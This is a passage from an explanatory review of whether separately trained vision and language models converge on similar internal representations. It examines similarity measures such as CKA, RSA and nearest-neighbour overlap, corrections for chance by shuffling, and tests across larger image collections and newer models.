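Their networks trained on several easy questions also matched the hard-question networks better than the hard-question networks matched each other. This casts doubt on how researchers often set a ceiling for similarity scores. They take the similarity between two people's brains, or between two good models, as the highest score to reasonably expect, and treat anything beyond it as noise. A network could reach this ceiling without being able to answer any of the hard questions.

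Lampinen and colleagues suggest that separately trained systems may look alike mainly because they have all learned the easiest features. A more optimistic explanation is that real constraints limit which representations a system can learn and use efficiently. They illustrate this with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A system can therefore compute with representations that are deliberately hard to interpret, but this method is too slow for many practical uses. That slowness may hint at why neural networks end up with simpler, more similar representations.

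### Inputs that look the same after a rotation

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that a symmetry in the inputs can also cause false negatives. In its simplest example, a network of four neurons represents directions. Each neuron responds most strongly to one direction, and these preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. A neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the input and the neuron's preferred direction, or 0 if the cosine is negative.

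Suppose one network's neurons prefer north, east, south and west, and another's prefer northeast, southeast, southwest and northwest. For the input "north", the first network produces (1, 0, 0, 0) and the second produces (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71), because north is halfway between two of its preferred directions. The inner product of the responses to north and east is 0 in the first network and 0.5 in the second. Rotating the first network's preferred directions by an angle φ of up to 90 degrees makes this inner product sin φ cos φ. A linear readout can recover the direction exactly from either network, but their CKA on the four compass directions is 0.82.

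If all directions are equally common, turning every input by 45 degrees leaves the overall collection of inputs unchanged, which means the inputs have a symmetry. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that turning the neurons' preferences in the same way doesn't affect how well the network can do any task that treats all directions alike. But the kernel changes, because it stays the same only when the representation itself is rotated or reflected, and turning these neurons' preferences doesn't do that. A measure that ignores rotations of the representation vectors can therefore still change when the inputs are rotated.

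In their main demonstration, they trained 1,000 autoencoders on 180 rotated versions of one image of a handwritten Japanese character. The neurons came to respond most strongly to different rotation angles, spaced at roughly even intervals, but the angle at which this pattern started varied between networks. The more the starting angles of two networks differed, the lower their CKA was (correlation −0.91). The starting angle had no clear relation to how accurately a network reconstructed the images (correlation 0.03).

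### Two networks that draw the same skull

So far we have counted networks as computing the same thing if they give the same answers. One could instead require them to reach those answers by the same steps. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks for which this choice matters. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws a picture. The paper's main example is a picture of a skull.

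The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. The software slightly changed the networks that generated the pictures each time, and no one had to aim for a particular picture. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout and random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the first network's picture of a skull. The two networks' pictures were effectively identical.

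Because the inputs are positions in a picture, each neuron's responses also form a picture, and Kumar and colleagues could look at every neuron's picture. The evolved network represented the skull's left–right symmetry in its early layers and had separate neurons for features such as the eyes and the mouth. The trained network was a disorganized patchwork that did not become symmetric until the output layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could widen the mouth or make the skull wink, but changing one in the trained network produced meaningless distortions.

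Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes one regularity, such as the match between the skull's two sides, in several unconnected pieces. It is entangled because changing one part of the picture disturbs others that should be independent. They think it is unlikely that a suitable rotation would reveal orderly features in the trained network, because the disorder remained when they looked at the neurons in a different basis and when they changed many weights at once in random directions.

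A low similarity score between these networks would be a false negative if "the same computation" means the same outputs, but correct if it means the same intermediate steps. The experiment shows that networks can match on every pixel and still represent the picture in very different ways. It is less informative about the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns networks that have to do well at many tasks, because each of these networks draws only one picture. It also compares evolution with gradient descent, so it doesn't measure how much two networks trained by gradient descent would differ.

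### Varying what two modalities share

The Platonic hypothesis predicts alignment between image and text models because images and text record the same events. Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, tested what happens when two modalities record partly different things. This is the most direct experiment on how differences between data affect alignment. It has four steps:

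1. Generate artificial data with some features that both modalities contain and some that only one of them contains.
2. Give each example a label that depends on a fixed number of these features, and vary how many of them are shared.
3. Make the second modality look different from the first by passing it through a nonlinear transformation that loses no information.
4. Train a separate network on each modality to predict the label, and compare the two with CKA.

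The maximum alignment across pairs of networks fell as unique features replaced shared ones. Our networks built from blocks show why. Suppose the label depends on eight features. If six are shared and each modality has one of its own, each network can represent seven features, six of them in common, so their CKA is 6/7, or 0.86. If two are shared and each modality has three of its own, their CKA is 2/5, or 0.40. Greater capacity can't raise either CKA if the networks represent all their relevant features equally strongly.

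When most of the relevant features were shared, deeper networks for the second modality aligned better, apparently because they could undo more of the transformation. When most were unique, extra depth still improved performance but did not reliably raise alignment, so networks can become more capable without becoming more alike. *To Align or Not to Align* (2025) varied how strongly training pushed two networks to align, and found that a stronger push improved performance, up to a point, when they shared a lot of information.

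Both hypotheses predict less alignment when the modalities share less information, so the case without any unique features is more informative. In that case, networks with enough capacity aligned well despite the transformation, which Tjandrasuwita and colleagues take as support for the Platonic hypothesis. But both networks learned to predict the same labels, so they had the same task and the same information. A harder test would give them the same information but different tasks. Lampinen and colleagues' networks did receive the same kind of input whichever questions they were trained to answer, and networks trained on both questions had representations that looked very different from those of networks trained only on the hard one.

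Tjandrasuwita and colleagues also tried to vary the unique information in real data. They took the Wikipedia images and captions from Huh and colleagues' test, deleted some characters from the captions, and replaced some pixels with noise. The highest alignment between language models and DINOv2 fell as the damage increased. At 5% damage, better language models aligned better with DINOv2, but at 25% they did not. This is weaker evidence than the results on artificial data, because the models had already been trained on undamaged material. A language model may respond erratically to a caption missing a quarter of its characters, which would lower its alignment even if unique information played no role.

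Training new networks on existing datasets avoided this problem. One dataset pairs images of digits with recordings of people saying them, so both modalities carry much the same information about the digit. The correlation between alignment and performance was 0.94 for the image networks and 0.97 for the audio networks. Another dataset consists of videos labelled with emotions, where words, voices and faces each contribute different information. All six of its correlations were negative, ranging from −0.15 to −0.37. Results for humour and sarcasm were mixed. Whether similarity rises with capability thus depends partly on the data, and image–caption pairs may be an especially favourable case.

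### How far the results carry over to large models

Experiments on small networks can show that an error is possible, but not how common it is in large models. The pixel experiment showed that this kind of false positive can also occur in a full-sized image classifier, although the experimenters had to add the pixels to produce it.

Lampinen and colleagues repeated their experiments with larger and more varied architectures. Transformers also represented simpler features more strongly in the layer just before the output, though an earlier part of the network sometimes represented complex ones more strongly. Among image classifiers, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour, the easiest feature to learn, most strongly. ResNets represented shape most strongly, although they also learned colour first, but this reversed when the researchers changed the images and questions. So large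 models probably represent some useful features much more strongly than others, but we can't assume these are always the easiest ones.

The effect of symmetry shrinks quickly as networks grow. In the example with directions, the most that turning the neurons' preferences can change the similarity of two inputs, on a scale where identical inputs score 1, is

(2/*n*) tan(π/*n*)

where *n* is the number of neurons and a multiple of four. This is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.0006 for a hundred. But the formula assumes that each neuron responds to half of all directions. The effect can remain large if neurons respond to narrower ranges, or if only a few of them do distinct work. In one of Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth's experiments, training left a network of 15 neurons with only four distinct preferred directions.

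Real photographs are also less symmetric than these inputs, because people usually take them upright. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found that rotating the images changed the kernels of three standard vision models, including DINOv2. They present this only as proof that the kernels can change, since it may well be appropriate for the models to treat upright and rotated images differently.

Kumar and colleagues have only indirect evidence that large models are fractured. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the sum wrong every time for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. Kumar and colleagues infer that it used different mechanisms for different objects. They acknowledge that such errors become rarer or disappear in larger models, but argue that the fracture may remain, since the trained skull network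 is fractured even though it behaves perfectly. Researchers would have to look inside the models to find out.

Researchers can run a test with a known answer on existing networks, without choosing what those networks compute. They simulate data from one network, then check whether their method identifies that network among the candidates. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) did this with simulated judgements about triplets of items. The method identified the right network less than 80% of the time, even with millions of triplets.

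## Surveys of vision and language models, corrected for chance

Surveys of large, separately developed models have no known answer to check against, so they test whether more capable models are more alike than less capable ones. Huh and colleagues ran two such surveys in 2024, one comparing vision models with each other and one comparing vision models with language models. Two groups have since reanalysed the second survey, and they disagree about what converges.

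### The two surveys of 2024

The first survey compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a collection of scenes. To rate each model's capability, Huh and colleagues fitted linear readouts to its representation for 19 classification tasks. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best model's performance. They then grouped the models by capability and averaged the mutual nearest-neighbour score, with *k* = 10, over the pairs in each group. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations.

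However, the strong and weak models probably differed in more than capability. Of the 78 models, one was untrained and 17 were vision transformers, most of them trained on very large collections of photographs. The other 60 were smaller convolutional networks trained by contrastive learning, 56 of them on image sets other than ImageNet and Places, many of which were artificial. If the weakest models were mostly those trained on artificial images, as seems likely, they also shared less training data than the strong ones did, and the Umwelt hypothesis would predict the same trend. A cleaner test would compare strong and weak models trained on the same images.

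The second survey used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. The language models came from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. The vision models were transformers trained in five ways:

- to classify labelled photographs
- to fill in hidden patches of an image (MAE)
- to learn from images without labels (DINOv2)
- to match images with their captions (CLIP)
- to match images with captions and then classify photographs (fine-tuned CLIP)

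For each caption, Huh and colleagues averaged the language model's vectors over all tokens, separately at each layer. They computed the nearest-neighbour score for every pairing of a language layer with a vision layer and kept the highest. This score rose roughly linearly with the language model's ability to predict web text, and more capable vision models also scored higher. CLIP scored highest, but it had learned from captions, so it is weaker evidence that separately trained models converge on similar representations. Its score fell after the extra training in classification, which suggests that specializing in one task can make a model's representations less similar to those of other models.

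The best score was the 0.16 mentioned earlier, which means that an image and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open how to interpret the remaining gap up to 1, but one of their experiments suggests that part of it is a real difference. They had a language model shorten detailed image descriptions to various lengths, and found that language models aligned better with vision models when the captions were longer. Some of the gap therefore comes from what short captions leave out, and neither better models nor less noise would close that part.

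It is also unclear whether the score has kept rising. Balestriero and LeCun measured 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a newer language model than any in the main survey. This result does not suggest a steady rise, although differences in the choice of layers and vision model may affect the comparison.

### Why wider models look more alike

Gröger and colleagues identified two ways a larger model can get a higher similarity score without having more in common with other models. The first involves width, the number of features in a layer.

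CKA adds up the squared covariance between every feature of one network and every feature of the other. In a finite sample, even two unrelated features have a covariance slightly above or below zero. Squares are never negative, so these accidents add up instead of cancelling out. Let *C* be the table of covariances between two unrelated networks with *d*₁ and *d*₂ features, measured on *m* inputs. If the features within each network are also uncorrelated and have variance 1, then on average

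‖*C*‖² = *d*₁*d*₂ / (*m* − 1)

CKA divides this total by a measure of each network's similarity to itself. When both networks have width *d*, the chance score is about *d*/(*d* + *m*). With *m* = 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks would score 0.11 at width 128, 0.50 at width 1,024 and 0.80 at width 4,096. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, chance CKA likewise approached 0.8, while RSA and the nearest-neighbour score stayed below 0.1. The chance level of the nearest-neighbour score is *k*/(*m* − 1), which doesn't depend on width.

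Width also inflates the score of networks that have something in common. Suppose two pairs of networks, one pair of width 1,024 and the other of width 4,096, would each have a CKA of 0.25 with unlimited inputs. On 1,024 inputs, the narrower pair would score about 0.63 and the wider pair about 0.85. A researcher comparing these scores would see convergence, even though the true similarity is the same in both pairs.

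The features of a trained network are correlated with each other, so the effect is smaller than in this example, but Gröger and colleagues also found it in real vision transformers. The score attributable to chance rose with the combined width of the pair (correlation 0.88) among models that differed only in width and were tested on the same 1,024 images. In the survey of language and vision models, widths ranged from about 200 to about 8,200, and more capable language models tend to be wider.

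### Why deeper models look more alike

The second problem comes from keeping only the best pair of layers. A vision model with 12 layers and a language model with 32 have 384 pairs of layers, and the highest of 384 chance scores will be well above the average one. If the chance scores have mean μ and their upward deviations are no more extreme than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then the expected maximum is at most

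μ + *c*σ √log(*L*₁*L*₂)

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the numbers of layers and *c* is a constant, for which 3 is large enough. For independent scores that follow a bell curve, the best of 4 is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, and the best of 384 about three. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so real models offer fewer independent chances than their number of layers suggests, but a deeper model still has more of them. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so both effects push in the same direction.

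### Correcting for both by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a procedure they call null calibration. For one language model and one vision model, it works as follows:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the highest score, *T*.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that the caption for the dog might now belong to the photograph of the jellyfish. Use the same shuffle at every layer of the language model.
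3. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers again, and again keep the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times, with a new shuffle each time.
5. Put *T* and all the shuffled scores in order, and find the threshold *t* that is 95% of the way up. With 500 shuffles there are 501 scores, and *t* is the 476th from the bottom.
6. Report the calibrated score

*T*_cal = (*T* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

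or 0 if *T* is below *t*.

Shuffling destroys only the match between images and captions and leaves each model's width, depth and kernel unchanged, so any similarity that remains must be due to chance. The correction rescales scores so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. In the example with width 4,096, shuffled networks would score about 0.80, so the raw score of 0.85 becomes (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25, the true value.

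Each repetition has to include the search for the best layers. When Gröger and colleagues instead calibrated every pair of layers separately and then took the highest result, deeper models still scored higher in simulations. The method also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If several photographs came from the same article, the shuffle would have to keep them together.

Shuffling can't correct for choices researchers make beforehand. Huh and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of a caption after finding that the last token alone gave no strong signal, and they chose the nearest-neighbour score after trying CKA. A few choices like these could hardly raise a score from 0.01 to 0.16, but they might make a trend look clearer than it would under other reasonable choices.

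### What remained of the trend

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to the second survey, using 12 language models and 17 vision models, which make 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models:

| Measure | What the models would have to share | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
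|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | The kernel, up to a change of scale | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | The same, with an earlier correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance, as a similarity | The whole cloud of points, up to rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour, *k* = 10 | The 10 nearest neighbours of each input | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour, *k* = 100 | The 100 nearest neighbours of each input | 0.79 | 0.79 |

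(The figures for Procrustes distance come from a smaller set of 48 pairs, all with DINOv2 models.)

The raw trend in CKA is compatible with the report by Huh and colleagues that CKA showed only a very weak trend, because a correlation depends on how steadily a score rises, not how far. A score that rose only from 0.50 to 0.52 could still have a correlation of 0.86 with capability. Likewise, the 0.84 for nearest neighbours means that agreement rises steadily with capability, but it doesn't indicate what level agreement will eventually reach.

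Gröger and colleagues conclude that the trend in measures of the whole kernel largely disappears. This fairly describes unbiased CKA, but the correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA is harder to interpret because the 204 pairs involve only 12 language models, too few to tell a weak trend from none. Shi and colleagues suspect that the correction also removed some real trends. On this evidence, there is no longer support for a shared kernel as the common target, but nobody has ruled it out.

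The similarity between neighbour lists remains after the correction, partly because chance contributed little to the score. If shuffled captions gave a best score of 0.02, for example, calibration would only lower 0.16 to 0.14. The correction accounts for chance but doesn't show how high two models with different inputs could score, so it doesn't settle how to interpret the original score.

All 204 pairs of models were more similar than chance, by both CKA and nearest neighbours, and most had the smallest *p*-value that 500 shuffles can produce, about 0.002. So each of these language models shares some structure with each of these vision models, even by a measure that rises little or not at all with capability. But the test shows only that the similarity is above chance, not that it is large. A nearest-neighbour score of 0.02, or one shared neighbour for every five inputs, would probably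 pass.

### The Aristotelian hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with a weaker "Aristotelian" one, that networks trained on different data, objectives and modalities are converging to "shared local neighborhood relationships". The Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, but not vice versa. They named it after Plato's student Aristotle, who discussed relations in his *Categories*.

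The hypothesis covers which inputs are neighbours, but not how far apart the neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues tested distances with a version of CKA that gives weight only to pairs of inputs that are very close together. After calibration, they found no alignment.

The results for video were similar. The nearest-neighbour score between video models and language models rose with the size of the language model, but only for the two larger video models. The smaller video models apparently limited the alignment no matter how good the language model was. CKA again showed no trend.

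All 12 language models in the reanalysis date from 2023 or earlier. The trend therefore holds among models much less capable than current ones, and neither survey can test whether it extends to current models.

### Separating neighbours from distances

In September 2026, You and colleagues objected that the comparison behind the Aristotelian hypothesis changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local, because it looks only at inputs close to each other, and it ignores exact distances. CKA is global, because it looks at all pairs, and it depends on exact values. If one shows a trend and the other doesn't, the reason could be either difference. They therefore set up four measures:

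| | Which inputs are related | How far apart the related inputs are |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Shared nearest neighbours | Shared nearest neighbours, weighted by agreement on distance |
| Global | Shared links of a spanning tree | Shared links of a spanning tree, weighted by agreement on distance |

A spanning tree connects all the inputs to each other with as few links as possible. You and colleagues use the minimum spanning tree, which has the smallest total length. To build it, sort all pairs of inputs from closest to furthest and go down the list. Link a pair if nothing connects them yet, directly or through other inputs, and skip it otherwise. With *m* inputs, the tree is complete after *m* − 1 links. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common:

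*S* = (number of shared links) / (*m* − 1)

The four photographs and captions from the beginning show how this works. In the vision model, the closest pair is the dog and the wolf, followed by the wolf and the cat. The next pair is the dog and the cat, but the wolf already connects them, so we skip it. The jellyfish then joins through the cat, the animal closest to it. The language model's tree links the dog to the cat, the cat to the wolf and the wolf to the jellyfish. Of the three links in each tree, only the one between the wolf and the cat is shared, so the score is 1/3.

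After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would explain, and the overlap generally rose with the size of both the language model and the vision model. You et al. conclude that agreement on which inputs are related extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

But much of their global measure is still local. If no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Each link can do this for at most two inputs, so at least half of the tree's links join an input to its nearest neighbour. In both trees above, all three links do. This may largely explain why the tree overlap and the nearest-neighbour score ranked the 204 pairs almost identically (rank correlation 0.968). You and colleagues acknowledge that individual links may join nearby inputs, and say that the measure is global only in the sense that the links together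 connect all the inputs. A stronger test would count only the links that join otherwise separate groups, such as the link between the jellyfish and the mammals in a larger collection with many jellyfish.

### How strictly the distances have to agree

To add distances, You and colleagues keep the same neighbours and links but give each shared one a weight between 0 and 1. They first divide each model's distances by a typical large distance in that model (the 90th percentile), so that a difference in overall scale doesn't count. The weight is then

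*w* = exp(−|log *D*_X − log *D*_Y| / τ)

where *D*_X and *D*_Y are the two models' distances for the same pair of inputs, and τ is the tolerance. If the distances are equal, the weight is 1. If one is twice the other, the weight is 0.5 at a tolerance of 1 and only 0.001 at a tolerance of 0.1. The last two columns give the average calibrated score as a share of its value without weights:

| Tolerance τ | Weight if the distances differ by 10% | Nearest-neighbour score that remains | Tree overlap that remains |
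|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The local and global scores fall almost together, which supports the view that the demand for matching distances matters more than the scale. But scores have to fall as the tolerance shrinks, unless the distances match exactly. The percentages in the table are roughly what we would get if the two models' distances for shared neighbours typically differed by about 17%. The importance of that difference depends on how much the distances vary within each model. If nearly all of a model's distances lie within 20% of each other, a 17% mismatch means the two models' distances agree very little.

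The trend with capability is better evidence, and You and colleagues tested it separately. Within each model family, they calculated the rank correlation between model size and calibrated score, then averaged the correlations across families. Scaling all the scores down by the same factor would not change these correlations.

| Models that vary in size | Relations compared | Distances ignored | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.0001 |
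|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Neighbours | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Language models | Tree links | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Vision models | Neighbours | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Vision models | Tree links | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.17 |

The trend weakened in all four rows by more than chance would explain. The results were similar when You and colleagues used cosine similarity instead of distance, when they measured distance along the local shape of the data, and when they compared language models with video models.

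The strictest column is weak evidence. At a tolerance of 0.0001, even a mismatch of 0.1% reduces a link's weight to almost nothing, so a few accidental matches can decide the score. Only 40% of the pairs still score above chance on the tree links at that setting. This noise would weaken a rank correlation even if the distances were converging. Each family also has only three to five models.

At moderate tolerances, larger language models agree hardly any better with vision models on distances than smaller ones do. Larger vision models, however, still agree better with language models at a tolerance of 0.01, where a 10% mismatch gets almost no credit. It would therefore be too strong to say that distances do not converge, and You and colleagues claim only that they converge much less than relations do.

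The list of each input's neighbours survives as a candidate for a common target after the correction for chance and the separation of relations from distances. So do the links of the spanning tree, although they are partly the same evidence. The distances between related inputs still show a weaker trend, which depends on the tolerance and on which kind of model grows. It is still unknown whether the ranking of all pairs would survive, because Gröger and colleagues do not list RSA among the measures whose trend with capability they calculated.

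## How far cross-modal agreement extends into fine detail

The neighbour lists that held up best in the surveys of image and text models came from only 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. In so small a collection, even a picture's nearest neighbour may not be much like it. Two models could therefore share many neighbours just because they sort pictures into the same broad categories. Sophia Koepke, Alexei Efros and two colleagues tested this explanation in *Back into Plato's Cave* by searching for neighbours among millions of pictures. (Efros is the critic of the Platonic hypothesis whom Quanta Magazine interviewed.)

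### Why ten neighbours among 1,024 mostly test categories

Suppose that 1% of pictures show dogs, and that two models agree on which pictures these are but order them in unrelated ways. In a collection of about a thousand pictures, each dog has some ten other dogs as neighbours. Both models list the same ten, so they score 1. In a collection of a million there are 10,000 dogs. Each model now picks ten of them, and two unrelated choices have almost nothing in common. If a category makes up a fraction *c* of the *n* pictures, the expected score is

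*s* = *k* / (*cn*)

as long as *k* is no larger than *cn*. With *k* = 10, the score for the million pictures is 0.001. If we raise *k* along with *n*, so that we always compare the nearest 1%, the score stays at 1. A stable score at the nearest 1% therefore can't distinguish models that share only categories from models that share everything.

Nearest neighbours become more specific as a collection grows. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged a collection from 1,024 pictures to a million, the average cosine similarity between a picture and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 in the vision model DINOv2. For captions in the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, it rose from 0.50 to 0.76. In a larger collection, a vision model might match a car with another car photographed from the same angle, while a language model might match the car's caption with one about the same make, so the two models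 no longer agree even though both matches are reasonable.

### From a thousand pictures to 15 million

Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries and looked for their neighbours in larger and larger collections, up to a million pictures from Wikipedia and 15 million from the wider web. The agreement score between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. When they compared the nearest 1% of each collection instead, the score hardly changed.

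A score of 0.008 among 15 million pictures is still about 12,000 times chance level. (Koepke and colleagues say about 800 times, which would be right for one million pictures.) But they point out that identical representations would share all their neighbours in a collection of any size. Among the examples they inspected, most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates, such as slightly shifted crops of one photograph.

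The fall in image–text agreement would mean little if any two models agreed less as the collection grew, so they also compared models of the same modality. Two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes agreed on the single nearest neighbour for about 60% of captions at every collection size. Two DINOv2 models agreed for 35–45% of pictures. Same-modality agreement fell by at most half over a range in which image–text agreement fell about fiftyfold. These are easy comparisons because each pair comes from one family, but agreement between DINOv2 and the vision half of CLIP, which do not share a training recipe, also stayed much steadier than image–text agreement.

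The fall persisted when Koepke and colleagues used larger models, models from other families, and layers chosen separately for each collection. It also appeared between text and video, and between text and audio. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 480 words, generated by Google's Gemini model, raised the scores but did not stop the fall.

Whether agreement rises with capability also depends on how fine the comparison is. Among a million pictures, better language models agreed more with DINOv2 on the nearest 1%, but not on the ten nearest neighbours. The trend Huh and colleagues reported is therefore in coarse agreement. A fine-grained trend would be harder to detect, though, because a score of 0.01 is only about a hundred shared neighbours across all 1,024 queries.

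### Several captions for one picture

The surveys paired each picture with exactly one caption, but people can describe a picture in many ways, and one caption can fit many pictures. Koepke and colleagues tested many-to-many pairings using data with 11 generated captions for each photograph and data with 12 generated pictures for each caption. The ten-neighbour score fell from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions, and from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added pictures.

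This result reflects a flaw in the score and is not evidence against the hypothesis. Suppose one caption comes with 12 pictures of the same dog. The nearest neighbours of each picture are the other 11, while the nearest neighbours of the caption must be captions of something else. The two lists don't overlap, however well the models agree. On the same vectors, CKA and RSA each varied by no more than 0.03. Koepke and colleagues accept this reading and call the fall a limitation of the protocol. The world's many-to-many pairings still matter for the theory, because Huh and colleagues' derivation holds strictly only for one-to-one observations.

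CKA and RSA also stay flat as the collection grows, because adding pictures doesn't change how a model represents the old ones. It only makes the ten-neighbour test stricter. Same-modality pairs pass the stricter test but image–text pairs don't, so the fall in image–text scores is evidence against a shared representation.

### Coarse and fine agreement on ImageNet

To find out what the modalities do share, Koepke and colleagues turned to ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Gemini described each photograph at several lengths, and they compared DINOv2 with 12 language models that read the descriptions. Their yardstick was the same-modality ceiling, the score that two good models of one modality reach with each other. By RSA, vision models from one family scored about 0.95 with each other, and DINOv2 scored about 0.82 with its successor DINOv3. The image–text scores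 came to the following shares of the vision ceiling:

| Measure | What it compares | Share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | The kernels, with most weight on the largest differences | 83–92% |
| RSA on class averages | The order of distances between classes | about 84% |
| RSA within classes | The order of distances among photographs of one class | 77–85% |
| RSA on all photographs | The order of distances between all photographs | 51–58% |

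CKA and RSA differ so much because they weight a representation's principal components differently. These are the directions in which the vectors vary, ordered from most to least variance. Let *uᵢ* be the list of all the photographs' positions along component *i* of the vision model, scaled to length 1, and λᵢ the variance of that component. Let *vⱼ* and μⱼ be the same for the language model. Then

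CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼ (*uᵢ*·*vⱼ*)² / √(Σλᵢ² Σμⱼ²)

A shared component with ten times the variance of another counts a hundred times as much. RSA gives every rank equal weight, so small components can affect it by changing which of two similar distances is larger.

Koepke and colleagues then kept only the largest components of each model. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B was highest, at 0.75, with three components. Adding the rest lowered RSA to 0.55 but changed CKA by only 0.01, because the first three accounted for 80% of CKA's weight. They tested 12 language models on both single photographs and class averages, and RSA peaked at three components in 23 of the 24 cases.

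They argue that the smaller components are not noise, because each model's agreement with its own full representation keeps rising as they are added back. But that agreement would rise even if they were noise, since adding them all back makes the shortened representation identical to the full one. Their same-modality controls are more convincing. RSA between two vision models, or between two language models, fell by at most 0.02 from its peak as the smaller components were added back. If those components were noise peculiar to each model, these scores would have fallen as well.

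Image–text agreement is also concentrated in the largest components of the joint-embedding networks. LeCun and Balestriero found a correlation of 0.70 in the first direction, falling to about 0.1 by the 60th. The shared part must still contain more than three broad distinctions, because in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that agreement on nearest neighbours collapsed when they kept very few dimensions. Keeping about 100 of a language model's 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions preserved most of that agreement.

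Koepke and colleagues conclude that the modalities disagree mainly within classes, but the table fits this conclusion poorly. Agreement reaches a larger share of its ceiling within classes than across all photographs. The ceiling within classes may be lower, which would raise that share. But the score for all photographs also depends almost entirely on pairs from different classes, because with 15 photographs per class, fewer than one pair in a thousand comes from the same class. Averaging the photographs in each class removes their individual details, and agreement rises. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how individual photographs of different things relate, such as whether a dog on a beach is closer to a boat at sea or to a cat on a sofa.

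### How little CKA depends on the right caption

*Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (Weng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) confirmed by another method that CKA is nearly insensitive to fine detail. The researchers replaced the captions of every photograph in a test collection with those of a different but similar photograph, so that one skiing scene might get the description of another. Two annotators agreed that about 61% of the substituted captions were wrong. CKA between DINOv2 and a language model was still 0.66, but it was only 0.46 when the researchers left 80% of the captions in place and shuffled the other 20% at random.

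CKA is provably an average over all pairs of photographs. A pair contributes more when the two models agree more on what distinguishes its two photographs, and near neighbours differ too little to contribute much. Pairs in which one caption was among the other's ten nearest made up 1.7% of all pairs but contributed only 0.26% of CKA.

Neighbour scores had a milder form of the same problem. Weng and colleagues tested 22 models built to match images with captions. After the substitution, agreement on 50 neighbours kept about three quarters of its advantage over random pairing, while the rate at which a model ranked the assigned caption first kept only about a tenth of its advantage. Two models can therefore score high on neighbour agreement or the earlier measure and still confuse one skiing scene with another.

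### Whether longer captions would close the gap

The gap could arise because a caption leaves out much of what a picture shows, or because the models organize the same details differently. Koepke and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by varying the length of the descriptions. Image–text scores rose with length but levelled off at 100–250 words, although Gemini wrote some descriptions of over 1,000 words. On the Wikipedia pictures, RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64 as the descriptions lengthened, while language models scored 0.92–0.99 with each other at every length. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap comes from how the models organize the details.

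The test does not support a conclusion that strong. Extra words may do little to distinguish one picture from another, and Gemini can describe only what it detects. The researchers also averaged the language model's vectors over all the words, which may blur details that are mentioned only once.

A comparison by Herbst and colleagues supports the conclusion better. It used DOCCI, a dataset of photographs with long human-written captions. Separately trained vision and language models shared just over 30% of their ten nearest neighbours, while two models of the same modality shared about 50%. Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which learned to place images and texts in one space, reached 44.5%, so the captions contained enough information for closer agreement than the separately trained models achieved. Joint training doesn't guarantee such agreement, since CLIP, which also learned from matched pairs, reached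 only 29%.

### Whether the trend continues in newer models

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether alignment keeps rising with capability, using 55 language models and the original 1,024 Wikipedia items. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a line relating alignment to benchmark performance in 19 older models, then used it to predict alignment in the 36 newer ones. They scored these predictions by R², which is 1 if they are perfect, 0 if they are no better than predicting the newer models' average alignment every time, and negative if they are worse than that.

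| Benchmark | R² in the older models | R² in the newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 |
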